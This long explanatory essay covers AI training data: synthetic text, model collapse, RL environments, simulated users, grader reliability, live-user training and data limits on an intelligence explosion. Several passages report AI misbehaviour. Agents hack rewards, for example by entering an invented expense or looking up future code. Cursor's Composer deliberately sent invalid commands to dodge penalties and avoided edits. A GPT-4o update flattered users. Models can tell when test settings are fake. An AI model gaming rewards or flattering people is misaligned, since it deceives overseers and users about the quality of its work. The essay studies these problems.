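The developers left almost half of their general web text unused but repeated the mathematical text more than five times. They limited each dataset to eight passes, because repeating data brings diminishing returns and can lead a model to memorise it. Good mathematical text was therefore already scarce for them, although most of the world's text remained unused.

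Paying people to write more would be an expensive way to fill such gaps. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

### How developers make synthetic text

The most cautious method is *rephrasing*. A developer asks a model to rewrite a web page as clear prose or as questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the page, but the model can restate each one in several forms.

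In *textbook-style generation*, the model receives only a topic or outline and writes a lesson with explanations and exercises. The facts come from what the model learned in training, so the lesson reproduces its errors and gaps.

*Filtered solutions* are a model's own answers that have passed a verifier. The problems they solve often come from human text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that turns pretraining documents into mathematics data. *It's All Training* describes a dataset built from about 3,000 problem templates by changing the numbers at random and recomputing each answer with software.

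Developers disagree about how much synthetic text to use. The tracker lists no synthetic tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, and about 8 trillion out of 17 trillion for Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, most of which trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a corpus of mainly web documents, with synthetic questions and answers added. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove model-written pages from its web data. These models differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which choice was best.

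### Comparisons at equal training

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of more than 1,000 models. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text written by a 7-billion-parameter model, or a mixture of the two. The researchers then measured each model's loss on held-out human writing from 15 sources, including Wikipedia.

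| Synthetic text | Result when used alone | Best share in a mixture with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as clear prose | No better than web text | About 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web text | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| Textbook-style lessons | Clearly worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

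At the larger data budgets, a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth as much training. The mixture also did better than rephrased text alone, so each kind of text added something the other lacked. The estimate of 30% for the best share of rephrased text is approximate because the search for it tested nothing between 20% and 50%, although the main experiments included 33%.

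The saving in computation is smaller when generating the synthetic text is included. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 14 billion operations to generate a token, while a 1-billion-parameter model uses about 6 billion to train on it. If a third of the tokens are synthetic, generating them adds nearly 80% to the computation for a single training run and reduces a five- to tenfold saving to roughly three- to sixfold. The larger model also has to process the original pages, which reduces the saving further. A developer can spread this extra computation over several models by training them on the same text.

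Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web text, whereas leading developers filter theirs heavily, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up pages that a good filter would have removed.

A more capable model did not always produce better training text. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear-prose versions were consistently worse. Kang and colleagues suggest that differences in variety or style may explain this.

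*It's All Training* reports a much stronger result for synthetic text. The researchers had models write questions, reasoning and answers based on passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, then trained a 600-million-parameter model on this material. They trained two otherwise identical models with the same amount of computation on human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. These two models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the researchers gave both some extra training on conversations and exam questions. The synthetic-text model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

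Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict varied human writing, which favours broad human data, while *It's All Training* tested how well models answer questions, and nearly all of its synthetic text consisted of tasks with answers. Even after their extra training, the human-text models scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad exam, so they may have learned facts they could not use in that format. The study did not test mixing its synthetic text with web pages, the option that did best for Kang and colleagues. Its models lagged well behind comparable ones on tests of broad web knowledge, which the developers attribute to the limited set of source articles.

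The label "fully synthetic" also applies only to the final text. People wrote the Wikipedia articles, and the models that turned them into lessons had learned from far more human writing. The result shows that developers can condense human text into a form that a small model learns from quickly.

Proportions of synthetic and human text that work for small models may not suit large ones. When Kang and colleagues increased model size instead of the amount of data, a mixture with two-thirds rephrased text became slightly worse than one with one-third. The developers of K2-Horizon chose their mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full production scale, which led them to include more web text. Microsoft AI found a similar effect with human text. It trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and the other with extra code. The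 science-heavy model was better at predicting unseen science text early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two high-quality but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. Synthetic text can be repetitive in the same way, so a short test may overstate its value.

### Model collapse

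Repetition becomes more serious when models train on the output of earlier models for many rounds. Such training can cause *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy.

A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 shows how variation can shrink when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. Each round draws 100 samples from the current distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and discards the samples. The next round draws from the new distribution. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, the fitted variance is on average (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 times the variance of the distribution that produced them. After k rounds the expected variance is 0.99ᵏ, about 37% of the original when k = 100.

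The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance after 100 rounds, which is below the average because a few runs with unusually large variances pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when fitting would keep the average at 100%, but the median would still fall to about 36%. Random errors compound from round to round, and no data from the original distribution remains to correct them.

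Rare events disappear first. In the original distribution, about one draw in 370 falls more than 3 from the mean. With the same mean and 37% of the variance, that drops to about one in 1.4 million. The fitted mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 from where it started.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can degrade in a similar way. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small model, each time on text written by its predecessor. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, the main finding was that rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed markedly. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

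Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in the same year that collapse came from discarding the old data. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For linear regression, they proved that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language and image models.

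The normal distribution behaves the same way. Suppose each round adds 100 new samples to the pool and refits the distribution to everything. In round k, the new samples make up 1/k of the pool, and refitting multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). The reductions shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below sin(π/10)/(π/10), or about 98.4%, of its original value.

| Rounds | Expected variance if new samples replace old | Expected variance if samples accumulate |
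|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

By round 100, only 1% of the pool is original, but each new batch has too little weight to shift the fit much. The last fit uses 100 times as many samples as the first, so a developer with a fixed budget could not keep training on the whole pool.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which collapse is likely. Kang and colleagues cite theoretical work concluding that even 1% synthetic data could do lasting harm. In their own experiments, rephrased text caused no such damage, though textbook-style text raised the loss much as the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results do not show what happens over many generations. *Context Collapse* cites a 2025 argument that researchers use "collapse" for several different failures, and that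 many of the catastrophic cases depend on unrealistic training setups.

Developers still take precautions. DeepSeek filters out web pages that software has generated in batches. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes selecting text by its entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable it is, estimated from the text alone. In repeated fine-tuning, this method limited model collapse better than filters that rely on a model's own probabilities. The paper also cites a finding that filtering for acceptable grammar can make collapse worse. Removing odd sentences may also reduce the variety that collapse threatens.

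### Silver and Sutton's argument for experience

Even an unlimited supply of human-quality text might not take a model beyond human knowledge. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in the existing human record. They also think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can improve a strong model.

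Silver and Sutton conclude that agents need data that improves as the agents do, which means data from their own actions. They imagine a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or an exam score, rather than from a person's opinion of the agent's plan. The stream would also record the steps of a task, which Reed complains are mostly missing from human writing.

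Silver and Sutton give the example of a system trained to reason like the people of its time. Such a system might have explained motion by spirits 5,000 years ago and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People needed experiments to move from one explanation to the other, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to need the same contact with the world to correct today's mistakes.

A model trained on human writing can surpass the individual people who wrote it. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, so a model that learns the most common answer can be right more often than each of them. A model can also combine findings from fields whose experts never read each other, or work out consequences of published measurements that nobody has noticed. These abilities don't help when everyone shares the same error, or when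 nobody has made the necessary measurement. Villalobos and colleagues similarly think that models will probably have to learn from interaction at some point to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

Human text is still the starting point for the leading language models whose developers have described their training. One reason, which also applies to robots, is that a learner starting from nothing would almost never earn a reward. MAI-Thinking-1 has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, so if it chose tokens at random, it would have about a 1 in 10⁵³ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer.

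MAI-Thinking-1's later training supports Silver and Sutton. Microsoft AI says the model had seen no worked reasoning from other models when reinforcement learning began. It learned to reason over thousands of training steps, using feedback on its own attempts, and the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The gains came from this practice, but the model had first been trained on 30 trillion tokens of human writing. Microsoft AI did not train a comparison model on synthetic text, so the result does not show that starting from only human writing was necessary.

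Silver and Sutton's argument allows agents to start from human data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker. They expect experience to overtake human data in quantity and quality, so the continued use of human text for pretraining does not refute them.

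Current training is still far from the long streams they describe. MAI-Thinking-1 practised mainly on mathematics, science and code, where developers can often check the results automatically. The largest K2-Horizon model practised in software sandboxes, with search engines and with simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcomes. Much of this experience comes from environments that developers built, with simulated users standing in for people.

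## Simulated users, workplaces and societies

An RL environment for an office agent usually consists of a copy of the software, a task, a simulated user and a grader. The simulated user is a second language model, which follows a written brief and answers the agent's questions. In an article for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on interviews and messages from 18 people who build or use such environments. They found growing demand for environments that imitate office work, such as updating customer records or filling in spreadsheets.

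### One office task

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file the expenses for a trip. The receipts are in the employee's mailbox: two hotel nights at $240 each, a taxi and a dinner with a client. The company pays up to $200 a night unless a manager has approved more. Each practice attempt has four steps:

1. *Reset.* A program restores the copied mailbox and expense software to the same starting state.
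2. *Work.* The agent receives the request and an image of the screen, and chooses where to click and what to type. The software updates its database and shows the next screen.
3. *Questions.* The agent asks who came to the dinner, and the simulated employee answers from its brief.
4. *Grading.* A program compares the database with its starting state. The attempt passes if the right amounts and the manager's approval are there and nothing else has changed.

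Each part can differ from real work.

| Part | In training | In a real office |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A tidy mailbox and a fast, stable website | Thousands of irrelevant emails, pop-ups, expired logins and a redesign every year |
| Task | One request with one correct result | The employee finds another receipt halfway through |
| User | Answers fully and at once | Replies "the usual people", or not until tomorrow |
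| Grader | Checks amounts and attachments | An accountant asks why the dinner cost so much |

Developers can add some of the missing real-world complications to simulated websites. *WebForge* (2026) inserts pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays into its generated websites, and *TimeWarp* (2026) builds several versions of the same site to imitate redesigns. Users who change their minds are harder to simulate. *Weblica* (2026), which trains agents on stored and generated websites, fixes the goal at the start of each attempt and lists changing goals and user corrections among its omissions.

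The model learns by comparing many attempts at the same task. In a common method, an attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 64 succeed or all fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Even at 2%, all 64 attempts fail 27% of the time.

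The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task. If the expense grader checked only the total, the agent could pass by entering one invented expense for the right amount. In coding tasks, models have looked up later versions of the project that contain the solution.

### What environments cost

A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Writing each task and its grader usually costs another $200 to $2,000. A website copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost across them.

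Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that developers will soon spend more on having a model practise a task than on writing the task. The company, which builds environments, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 each time a task is used. Five uses would cost $2,400. The result depends heavily on the token price. At $3 per million, five uses would cost $480, which is in the lower part of the range of costs for writing the task.

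A $1,000 task used five times, with 64 attempts each time, costs about $3 per attempt before any computation. Tian and colleagues' simulated robot episodes cost less than a third of a cent each, although that figure left out the work of building the simulator. Practice on office tasks is more expensive because people have to specify much more of each task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said task writers need job knowledge and prompting skill more than machine learning expertise. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor, which supplies such workers, describes a shift from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

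Finding experts is easier than checking their work. One interviewee wondered how to ensure that contractors weren't using language models to write the tasks. Another complained that many website copies are buggy and useless because their makers had a model write the code and did little else.

### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench is a set of tests in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did.

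The simulated customers were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person might say only that they wanted to return something. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while the models tended to change the subject and try another approach.

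Better models were not reliably better at simulating customers. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role. When they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviours moved closer to the human pattern, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

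τ-bench's pass and fail grades also differed from the human customers' judgements. The customers considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgement isn't a perfect standard, because a customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order. The participants were also acting out a script and had no money at stake.

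Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 of the shopping tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to those where it had always succeeded, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With Americans the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39% on the tasks where its success rate in simulation was 60%.

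Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵), so some of the "impossible" tasks would have gone better in a second simulation too. The choice of tasks does not explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups worked from the same pool. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers were a worse guide to the second group.

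Changing only the model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

Both studies used simulated customers to test agents, not train them. Training with them could do more harm, because an agent whose customers volunteer everything gets little practice at drawing information out of people who are vague or annoyed.

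### From copied websites to live ones

Developers copy websites partly because it is hard to train agents on the real ones. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that anti-bot defences blocked about 38% of the tasks in one test set of live websites, and that 22% of the tasks in another were obsolete because the sites had changed. A coding agent can now do most of the copying. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a site, writes a working imitation, and keeps testing and correcting it.

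*WebHarbor* added human reviewers because coding agents overlooked many faults. In a pilot, 13 of 26 copied sites had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. The project's 57 volunteers took about five months to produce 153 sites.

The team then trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on 123 of the copies. They compared the resulting agent with OpenWebRL, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 704 live websites. The table gives success rates as percentages.

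| Test | Websites | Grader | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Live | Language model | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | Language model | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena | Self-hosted | Program | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebHarbor | Copies | Program | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The agent trained on copies did best on every test, including the live ones. But the other two models' live-site scores come from an earlier report by OpenWebRL's developers, and the websites may have changed since then. The two agents also practised different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on copies.

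The measured gains seem to depend heavily on the grader. Practice on copies raised scores by more than 20 points where a language model judged the results, but by less than three where a program checked them. Part of the difference may be that the live tests mostly involve looking things up, which may be easier to learn. But on WebHarbor's own test, where both graders were applied to the same tasks, a language-model judge recorded a gain of six points and the program recorded less than one. A language model also supplied the reward during training, based on the agent's final answers, so the agent may have learned partly to give answers that such judges accept.

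*Fara-1.5* (2026), a report from Microsoft, tested whether training on copies of websites improves a model's performance on the real ones. The developers copied Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, recorded a stronger model completing tasks in the copies, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate the recordings. On the real sites, its success rate was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Practice on the copies did carry over, but the difference also includes the benefit of having more practice of any kind. A model trained on the full Fara dataset, most of which came from live websites, reached 89.8%.

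Copies of applications can also supply training data that can't be safely collected on live sites. When Fara's developers collect data on live sites, a filter stops any attempt in which the simulated user's reply could lead the agent to open an account, pay for something or send a message. Their earlier model, Fara-7B, had learned only from the open web, and it completed 18.8% of tasks in copies of applications such as email and calendars. The newer 9-billion-parameter model, which had practised in those copies, completed 71.8%. It also started from a better base model, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

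The quality of the copies affects what transfers. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared agents trained in unchecked synthetic websites with agents trained by its full method, which verifies the sites and rewards agents along the way. The full method raised success by 6.2 points on tasks compatible with WebArena, and by 14.2 and 16.5 points on two tests that were more like the training sites.

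### Graders and the people who use the work

Software projects offer an unusually good check on automatic graders because their *maintainers* decide whether to accept proposed changes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent passes if its change, or *patch*, satisfies the tests that accompanied the original human solution.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by AI agents (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the agents' results to this baseline, so that an approval rate of 34% counted as 50%.

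Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

The agents had one attempt each and could not revise their work after comments, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the proportion may differ for current models. METR does not claim that the agents were unable to satisfy maintainers. The result still matters for training, because rewarding an agent only for passing tests gives it no incentive to write code that people want to keep.

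OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified a few weeks before METR published. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the company's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that such tests were written to check one particular change, so they may fail good solutions that work differently. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In its own small check, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems. Automatic tests can therefore pass low-quality code and also reject correct code that uses a different method.

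People also apply stricter standards to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test began. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the same model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of tasks in a test of office work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several documents.

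Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reported that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from the organisation's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. By contrast, the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed more than 80% of WebHarbor's test tasks. The two sets of tasks differ too much for the gap to measure what simulation leaves out, but success in copied software is a poor guide to whether an employer would accept a model's work.

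### Learning from live users

A developer with enough customers can train on their reactions and avoid simulating them. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, does this with two models. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

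0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor collects the reactions, updates the model and releases the new version within about two hours. The speed matters because the method needs data from the version it is updating.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Together these imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model improved mostly by leaving out suggestions that people did not want.

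Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks, starting in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user. They therefore add training on real users' reactions, and can release an improved version every five hours. In a trial comparing versions on real users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor does not publish the underlying rates or margins of error, and the gains are small compared with those agents have made in simulation. However, Composer already worked well before this training, which makes further improvement harder.

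Models can also hack the reward in live training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to its tools, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately sending one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulator does, because they are trying to get something done.

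Users are less likely to object when a model learns to please them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. Small trials with users had looked favourable before the release. Code offers some protection because users will object to a program that doesn't run, but they may also keep an edit because they haven't noticed its bug.

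### Could a whole society be simulated?

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes going much further than a simulated office, to closed worlds in which societies of AI agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete. The aim is to find designs for AI that cares about others before anyone builds a powerful version. In the final test, the winning agent gains magical powers and must choose whether to rule alone or give up its own life to revive all the others. Human judges score the agents, but the scores never enter the simulated world, so the agents cannot learn to perform for the judges.

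That protection is incomplete. Developers would keep the designs that score well and discard the rest, so designs that only appear generous could survive, much as policies that exploit a simulator's errors do. The test also depends on the agents not knowing that their world is artificial. Models increasingly recognise artificial test settings, and in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake. Cannell would prevent this by withholding the knowledge agents would need to suspect it, which rules out training them on the ordinary web.

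A larger objection applies to the hope that a simulated society would produce new knowledge as ours did. Human knowledge came from billions of people who tried things, mostly failed, and passed on what worked. Medicine needed bodies that responded to drugs, metallurgy needed ores, and trade needed buyers, whose preferences some sceptics think nobody can simulate. To repeat that process, a developer would have to rebuild the people, the materials and the institutions that sorted good ideas from bad. If the simulated chemistry omits a reaction, the agents will not discover it. The developer could instead give the agents human knowledge, but then the society starts with the results of that process without showing that it can reproduce them.

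The objection is weaker for mathematics, where the answers follow from the rules, and for Cannell's own purpose, because a test of generosity needs believable conflicts of interest rather than accurate chemistry. The number of agents would still be a problem. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, if the agents share most of their memories and skills. Even at one processor per agent, a society as large as today's would need about 8 billion processors.

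Estimates of the cost of rerunning evolution give a sense of what it would take to start without any human knowledge. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered simulating 10²⁵ nerve cells over a billion years of evolution. At 1,000 operations per second for each cell, finishing the simulation in one year would take

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. Their full range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, mainly because a nerve cell can be simulated in more or less detail. They concluded that matching evolution directly would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. They also thought that engineers could save a great deal, since much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence.

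Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) gives a central estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations for evolution. It multiplies roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ operations per second, based on 10²¹ worm-like animals each performing 10⁴ operations per second.

Both calculations count only the activity of nervous systems, which in effect assumes that simulating the animals' environment takes little computation. Rudin and colleagues' work on walking robots suggests that it could take far more than the nervous systems do. Their graphics processor simulated about 2,450 robot-seconds of walking every second. If the processor performed 10¹³ operations per second, each robot-second took about 4 billion, including the training. Even if physics accounted for only 1% of that, one rigid robot on rigid ground needed 40 million operations per simulated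 second, or 4,000 times Cotra's figure for a worm's nervous system. At that rate, including the environment would raise the total from 10⁴¹ to about 4 × 10⁴⁴.

A simulated world that takes less computation might be enough, because intelligence may not depend on realistic physics, and many animals can share one landscape. The comparison also reverses for large brains, since common estimates for a human brain are around 10¹⁵ operations per second, far more than it takes to simulate a walking body. Simulated scientists would again need an environment that takes a lot of computation, because their instruments would have to give correct results for molecules and materials.

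Existing experiments with societies of language-model agents avoid these costs by starting with models trained on human text. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in a simulated town and gave one the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news spread until 13 agents had heard of it, and five of the 12 invited came at the right time. The agents were too agreeable and rarely refused a suggestion, a fault Zhou and colleagues later found in simulated customers.

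Agents simulate people more accurately when they are based on data from real individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a separate agent. The agents predicted their subjects' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Much of the information the simulation needed came from the interviews, and the survey measured what people say rather than what they would do in a new situation.

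*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, ran simulations with up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs, voted on tax rules and spread a religion that the researchers had introduced. Altera acknowledged that such agents could not show how institutions like money or democracy first arise, because the underlying models' training data already described them.

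## How far capability can grow without contact with the world

AI research depends less on the outside world than medicine or trade does, because most of it takes place on computers. AI systems could therefore improve AI software inside a data centre, and each improved system could speed up work on the next. If progress accelerated this way without more hardware, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Researchers disagree about whether it would lead quickly to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, or only to AI that is very good at AI research.

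Reed, whose essay dates from May 2026, grants that AI systems may soon take over AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would follow quickly. His argument has five steps:

1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies do not have data that would let their models practise.
3. Better sample efficiency, which means learning a skill from less data, cannot fix this, because for most tasks the data does not exist.
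4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fix it either. Automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand, and some data comes into existence only when people in a market act on their preferences.
5. The data will therefore become available only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

In September 2026, Forethought published a paper answering arguments of this kind. Forethought's podcast page, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), lists the paper's author as Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there. Davidson expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

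### Practice and missing records

Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven models' abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize describes building RL environments as a job in which one engineer spends a week fixing one model failure. Reed infers that models get good at whatever developers let them practise, and sees no reason why automating AI research would change that.

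Davidson accepts much of this, and does not expect a network trained on AI research to be able to do every other job immediately. But he disagrees about how much practice a better learner would need. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. By 17, however, the teenager has spent roughly 100,000 waking hours learning how objects, streets and people behave. A system that had practised only digital tasks would have to get that background from text and video, or manage without it.

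Reed asks how good models would have become at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other work now lacks the kind of data that the internet provided for programming. Training a model without records of people doing the work, he argues, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at the game.

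Davidson agrees that companies would lack these records when the explosion ended. He expects them to collect the records then, when models would need far fewer. A simple formula shows what this assumes. The time needed to gather enough examples of a job is

t = N/(k r)

where N is the number of examples that today's methods would need, k is how many times more efficient the new method is, and r is the number of examples people record each day. If r is zero, no improvement in k helps, so Reed's third step is correct as stated. But r is zero only until somebody starts recording. After that, a hundredfold improvement turns 1,000 days of collection into ten.

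Nobody knows how large k could become. Reed cites analysts who attribute most recent efficiency gains to better data instead of better algorithms. Davidson finds it plausible that data explains a large share, and says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved. He hopes AI researchers can make progress through better training algorithms, synthetic data, better *in-context learning* (in which a model picks up a task from what it has just read, without any change to its weights), or entirely new approaches. Learning from little data is possible, since people do it, but that doesn't prove automated researchers would work out how to do it within a year.

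### Information that a simulator's builders lack

Reed's fourth step relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a model were evaluating whether a new algorithm had made its successor better at winning a US presidential election. Reed argues that a test score would not be enough to establish this. He cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass automatic tests. An isolated AI system could keep improving on its tests while only appearing to approach superintelligence, which he calls a Goodhart Singularity.

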